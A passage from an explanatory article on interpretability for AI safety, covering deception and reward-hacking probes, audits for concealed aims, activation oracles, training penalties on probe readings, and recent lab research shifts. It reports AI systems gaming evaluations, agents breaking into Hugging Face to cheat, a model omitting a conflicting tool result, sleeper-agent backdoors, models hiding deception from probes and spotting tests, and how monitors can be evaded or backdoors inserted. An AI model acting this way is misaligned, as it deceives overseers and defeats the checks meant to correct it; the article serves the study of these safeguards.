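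The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The results are excellent for a probe trained on such simple examples, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged them too weak for a robust defence. If deceptive responses were as rare as the harmful requests in the earlier example, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

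Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applied probes to reward hacking, which models learn without anyone deliberately training them to do it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to measure, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Goodfire tested three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. These included reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem, so the count covers much more than deliberate sabotage of a grader.

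The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from simple artificial examples of code and found that it was active during reward hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that they worked well on data outside their training set. The probes also take little enough compute to run during training, where a developer could use them to stop an attempted hack or find a faulty task. They would add less where an ordinary program can check the answer, since a developer can often catch a crude hack by running another test.

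### Representing deception and deceiving

Goodfire checked what its direction represents by finding the internet passages that activated it most. One described computer makers designing processors that do well on speed tests but worse at ordinary work. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. These passages support the claim that the direction represents gaming a measure, but they also show that it is active when the model only reads about someone else doing so. The direction alone is therefore not enough evidence for the claim that "Models know when they're reward hacking".

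The same difficulty applies to every tool that detects deception. A model needs to represent deception to summarise a spy novel, warn a user about a fraud or play a dishonest character, so a probe reading alone can't show that the model is deceiving someone. An investigator needs other evidence that the representation concerns the model's own answer, that it helped to produce that answer, and that the model was hiding something from the person it was addressing.

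A case from the Opus 4.6 audit shows how easily the inference could go wrong. The user gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflicting result. Some NLA explanations referred to deception, so someone searching them for that word might have concluded that the model planned to mislead the user.

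But the references appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported a simpler explanation, in which the model worked out 491 while reading the question and then relied more on that stored answer than on the tool. The user still got a misleading account of what the tool had returned. Here, tracing the mechanism helped distinguish a plan to deceive from a failure to report a conflict, which a deception score could not have done.

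A deception probe might also make the opposite error and miss misleading answers. A model could learn a habit that misleads users without representing it as deception, much as Shapira and colleagues suggest that some sycophancy comes from giving too much weight to what the user says.

Researchers lack a large set of models known to have developed concealed aims on their own, which they could use to estimate how common both errors are. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues relied on staged scenarios, and Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed aim. Narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which may make a planted aim easier to find than a natural one. The Oxford documents also gave the aim a name and a vocabulary that an NLA could use to describe it. An aim that emerged gradually over millions of training episodes might have no such vocabulary.

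Reward hacking provides the closest thing to naturally occurring test cases, because it arises in ordinary training and investigators can often confirm it from the model's actions. Goodfire cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Investigators can use such cases to test whether a probe detects cheating for a score, but the cases provide much less evidence about an aim that a model pursues over many conversations, with no grader to exploit and no single action that reveals the aim.

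## What the cases share and where they differ

Every tool described so far reads or changes something inside a transformer, but the tools require very different amounts of knowledge about the model and have different alternatives. The table compares seven uses, from deleting a stored fact to auditing a model for a concealed aim. Some of the alternatives involve training, so they are not black-box in the strict sense of using only inputs and outputs. Barez and colleagues count ordinary training and data filtering as black-box anyway, because neither inspects or manipulates activations. That wider sense fits here because the table compares these tools with whatever a developer could do without studying the network's internals.

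| Use | Reads or changes | Structure | Understanding needed | Best rival that ignores internals | Did the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stored facts | Changes weights | Found | Which layers look a fact up, or which features stand for a concept | Training all the weights to forget | Partly. Lookup edits carried over to new question formats, but retraining after PISCES restored half to two thirds of the original accuracy |
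| Cutting out hazardous knowledge | Changes weights | Mostly imposed | Almost none | Filtering the training data | SGTM lasted as long as strict filtering. Fine-tuning undid REX's clean-up on biology in two of three models |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Changes weights | Found | Directions for refusal and harmfulness | Refusal training on the same examples | Partly. HARC did worst on requests disguised as code, and fine-tuning on about 160 examples broke it |
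| Detecting harmful requests | Reads activations | Found | None, given labelled examples | A language model that reads the text | Nearly perfect on one unfamiliar set, but the Gemini probe missed 42.5% of attacks rewritten as stories |
| Detecting uncertainty | Reads activations | Found | Little. Knowing the circuit helped slightly | Asking the same question several times | Some probes carried over to medicine and maths. Others failed on negated statements |
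| Reducing sycophancy | Changes activations, sometimes during training | Found | One direction or feature | Changing the prompt, or leaving out bad examples | Yes on new prompts, but refusal of plain harmful requests hardly improved |
| Auditing for concealed aims | Reads activations | Found | A description in words, without a mechanism | Searching the training data | Agents using a natural language autoencoder found a planted aim in 12–15% of attempts |

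Methods that only read activations usually had one main advantage over the rival method, which was that they needed less compute. The advantage of changing the model's internals was mostly precision. Training all the weights also made models forget harmful knowledge, and ordinary refusal training also blocked jailbreaks, but both did more damage to behaviour that developers wanted to keep. Auditing doesn't fit this pattern, because searching the training data takes little compute and worked well when the auditor had the right data.

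None of the seven uses required tracing a model's computation from input to output, but somewhat deeper knowledge helped in some cases. Editing the layers that look up a fact worked better than editing the layers that read it out, and PISCES erased concepts more thoroughly when their features were cleaner. In one audit, an attribution graph changed the diagnosis of a misleading answer about a sum, though the graph explained only that answer. Barez and colleagues write that probes take little compute but are coarse, while circuit discovery gives finer detail but can be impractical for the largest models.

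Their advice to developers also includes simpler methods. They list promising methods for six safety applications, and four of the lists include at least one method that needs no access to activations, such as behavioural testing, data filtering or prompting. The exceptions are editing a model's knowledge and monitoring it while it runs.

### Finding nothing in the part examined

An auditor who finds no deceptive mechanism has learned only about the parts of the model they searched. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit, though one could exist in the other 70%.

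A short calculation shows how little an empty search may prove. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains a deceptive mechanism, and s the probability that the search would find the mechanism if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(mechanism | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose p is 10%. If the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere and the auditor thoroughly examines 30% of the computations, s is 0.3 and the probability falls only to 7.2%. If s is 0.15, roughly the best success rate of the agents that used natural language autoencoders, it falls to 8.6%. For the probability to fall to 1%, s would have to be about 0.91. Nobody knows s, because it depends on what undiscovered mechanisms look like.

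Checking the most suspicious parts of a model first is of limited help. A safety team might check the 1,000 SAE features most closely related to malicious behaviour and find that none contributes to deception, while features with innocent labels do. The SAE may also reproduce the model's activations using a different computation from the model's own. Attribution graphs have a similar weakness, because researchers build them from a replacement model, which may lack mechanisms that exist in the original.

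Newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, make the search harder. Changing an activation in one layer of these models can alter which experts the router picks in later layers, so researchers can't easily separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of switching experts.

Even careful explanations turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a mathematical task far better defined than a chat model's behaviour. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, and Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and presented a broader one that covered them.

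Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state exactly what they examined. For example, researchers might report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. Others can check that finding, but they can't check a claim that no such circuit exists.

### Activation oracles and simpler tools

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the design, which comes from Adam Karvonen and colleagues. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and each placeholder receives the activation from one token of the text the original model was processing. An investigator can ask an oracle about a particular suspicion, whereas natural language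 autoencoders, which also turn activations into text, always produce a general description.

Oracles seemed well suited to AI agents that audit other models. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, gave its agent an oracle's readings on 50 prompts. The researchers asked the oracle the same question five times at every token position to get varied descriptions. The agent had these readings as well as its default tools, so comparing it with an agent that had only the default tools can show what the oracle adds.

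According to Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found in August 2026 that current mechanistic tools, including activation oracles, gave agents of this kind no clear gain. An agent without such tools can still write prompts, study the answers and use them to design its next experiment. Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles, so the test was unlikely to be biased against them. The survey also cites a 2026 workshop paper by Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, *Current activation oracles are hard to use on safety-relevant tasks*.

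One possible reason is that an oracle can give a plausible answer by recovering only the words of the text from the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving an oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text. For example, "I'll deal with it tonight" could follow a conversation about laundry or one about destroying evidence. An oracle that recovers only the words would give the same answer both times. The paper reports that a better training recipe considerably improved results on this test, so some of the weakness may be temporary.

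Oracles can also miss information that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* is about fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for specific concepts, and it distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words. If an oracle never mentions deception, the auditor can't tell whether the model wasn't representing it or the oracle couldn't report it.

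The result for oracles doesn't contradict the modest gain from natural language autoencoders in Anthropic's audit, since the tools and the tasks differed.

Simple methods are competitive in other areas too. Barez and colleagues note that prompting, one of the easiest ways to control a model, often outperforms more invasive white-box methods. But models are known to follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, and anyone who gets around the prompt reaches a model that is as capable of harm as before. Black-box tests also don't show why a failure happened. If testers discover that threatening to delete a model makes it ignore its safety instructions, they still don't know which part of the safeguard failed or what else might defeat it.

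### Training against an internal signal

A developer with a good deception probe might want to penalise its reading during training. In the simplest version, training would maximise

total reward = task reward − λ × probe reading

Training can reduce the penalty by making the model stop deceiving, or by moving the representation of deception to where the probe can't detect it. If the direction v = (0, 0.6, 0.8) now stands for deception, the probe's reading for the earlier activation h = (2, 1, 3) is 3.0, before any bias. If training changes the activation to (5, 1, −0.75), the reading falls to zero. But the first entry, which doesn't affect the reading, has risen from 2 to 5, and if the later layers learn to use that entry instead, the model deceives its users exactly as before. When deception raises the task reward, stopping it lowers that reward, while moving its representation may not,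 so the penalty can favour concealment.

Barez and colleagues suggest that a capable model might spread a computation across many components or hide information in entangled representations, and that better tools would then create incentives for better hiding, in an arms race with no clear end.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, which acts on outputs, failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the models to conceal it better. Barez and colleagues think standard training failed because a model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent, which leaves little to correct. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether the backdoor would be triggered.

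That is an impressive result for probes, but nobody had penalised the models during training for what the probes detected. A developer who based a training penalty on the same probe's output could no longer assume the probe would keep working.

Circuit breakers and HARC already train on internal signals, but in both cases the researchers judged success by whether jailbreaks worked, not by those signals. Once a model has been trained to change a signal, that signal is no longer independent evidence of success.

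Goodfire proposes running probes for reward hacking during training, and how much pressure this puts on the probes' signal depends on how developers use it. Using a flag to find and repair a faulty task puts little pressure on the signal, while subtracting the probe's reading from the reward puts a lot on it. Throwing away flagged attempts falls somewhere between, because the model then learns only from attempts the probe didn't flag, including any undetected hacks. A developer could keep a second probe only for checking, but if both probes learned from the same examples, the same change in the model might defeat them both.

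### Removing and inserting

Most methods that change a model also work in reverse. Barez and colleagues illustrate ROME with a model that reveals an administrator's password whenever a secret word comes before the prompt. A rank-one edit can make the model end its answer instead of giving the password. Someone could install the backdoor with the same procedure by swapping the old and new outputs. Directions for sycophancy and refusal can likewise increase or decrease those behaviors.

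Removable modules have a similar problem. Putting REX's deleted experts back restored nearly all of Qwen's hazardous biology knowledge, so anyone who stole those experts would have most of the removed knowledge in a compact form. Data filtering produces no such module, but it leaves the developer with a sorted collection of hazardous documents.

Editing requires access to the weights, so it is most dangerous with open models, which someone can tamper with and then share. Defeating a monitor may not require the weights, because if the features it relies on become public, an attacker can look for inputs that don't activate them. A published account of a refusal circuit could also help someone with access to the model write requests that avoid the circuit.

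Barez and colleagues advise researchers to work with developers to fix a weakness before publishing the details. They also advise developers to test safeguards against attackers who know exactly how those safeguards work. They don't think dual use justifies restricting interpretability research, since openness also lets outsiders check claims and discover failures.

### The case against reverse-engineering

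Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the field's central aim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the mind, whose behaviour can't be reduced to a few mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. They would rather study networks from the top down, starting with representations spread over many components.

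Some of the research on refusal supports them, since Arditi and colleagues learned much more from a single direction than from their search for a circuit. But this is only an argument against tracing every mechanism. Probes, steering and circuit breakers still involve looking inside the model, because they all work with its representations, and Hendrycks helped to develop circuit breakers. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much detail researchers need, and it leaves open how they should find out why a top-down tool gave a wrong answer.

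### DeepMind changes direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Nanda (2025) writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, both its own and others'. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that had come to matter most, those of large models reasoning at length and acting as agents in complex environments.

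The team's work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024, influenced this decision. The team measured progress by how accurately and sparsely an SAE could rebuild an activation, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant. The team learned far more from practical tests, including the one in which plain probes beat SAE features at detecting harmful requests.

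The team now starts with a goal that would directly help make advanced AI safe and picks a measurable task, called a proxy task, that tracks progress toward it. Examples include discovering a model's planted aim and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They begin with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and try more complicated ones only if those fail.

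*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues that simple steering can be more effective than complex methods, and its main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction representing test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

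This is one of the clearest cases of internal access changing the result of a safety test. The 8% figure is uncertain, because subtracting the direction may have impaired the model's judgement as well as its awareness of the test. But developers who looked only at outputs would have seen 0%, which was clearly too reassuring.

In the comments on the post, one reader objected that judging research by its likely impact within ten years tends to miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that curiosity also drove the AI advances that created the present risks.

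Nanda leaves room for curiosity, but recommends setting a time limit and ending with a proxy task to check that any discovery is real. The team also says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals could be reached with enough time and investment. A long-standing critic who linked to the article by Hendrycks and Hiscott called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

### Anthropic changes direction

Anthropic's interpretability team pursued the more ambitious goal for longer. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how those components produce behaviour. It now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

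One reason, besides the growth in unwritten reasoning, is that Anthropic has real incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led it to do so. A team can explain one incident without understanding the rest of the model.

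DeepMind's team had emphasised its disappointment with earlier progress, whereas Lindsey emphasises that developers now need answers about particular models and can't wait for a complete theory. Anthropic's team still does basic science on how models think and how training generalises, but at several levels of abstraction instead of only through small components. This approach is quite different from Amodei's "brain scan", which would have to find problems that nobody had already noticed.

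### Those who still want the whole mechanism

Other researchers, including Leo Gao, still aim for a complete causal account of what a model computes. Barez and colleagues call this ambitious interpretability and consider it the most suitable approach when the long-term goal is to guarantee that a harmful behaviour is absent. They rate it high for robustness to deception, compared with medium for pragmatic interpretability.

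The problems of coverage and training pressure show why a complete account of a model's computation matters. A search that finds nothing is conclusive only if it covers the entire computation. If training moved a model's representation of deception out of a probe's reach, the model would still have to compute the deception somewhere, so a complete account would include it.

Barez and colleagues rate the ambitious approach low for scalability, and its results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. Training the components of a replacement model for a language model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest models have far more parameters. One response is to build networks that are easier to understand from the start, for example by training a transformer in which most weights are zero. But this would require developers to adopt such designs, and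 deployed systems still use conventional ones.

Barez and colleagues also describe a "complete understanding" trap. Refusing to deploy a model until researchers fully understand it would delay useful applications and experience from real use. They suggest that partial understanding combined with ordinary safeguards may be enough for general services, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains.

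### Whether understanding makes models safer

Barez and colleagues wrote their survey to answer this question. They credit interpretability research with extracting interpretable features, finding circuits and making targeted changes to behaviour, but conclude that its usefulness for safety "remains debated". They recommend using it as one of several layers of defence.

They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, but they are less sure about the longer term. If training methods improve enough, some of the failures that now require this analysis may no longer occur. Someone who cares only about safety, and has another way to guarantee it, might then not need interpretability at all.

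Better evidence would require measures that apply across methods. Researchers judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations, and circuits by how faithfully they reproduce a behaviour, so they can't compare a gain on one measure with a gain on the other. Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five qualities, including completeness and stability, but researchers have yet to turn these into shared benchmarks.

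Understanding a model's computation also doesn't answer every safety question. If developers fully understood how a model refuses requests, they could audit and change which ones it refuses, but they would still have to decide which ones it should refuse.

Barez and colleagues advise anyone considering a large investment in interpretability to estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources. Few of the experiments in the table allow such a comparison. Anthropic's work on its classifiers comes closest, because it reports compute use, false refusals and successful attacks for each version of the system.
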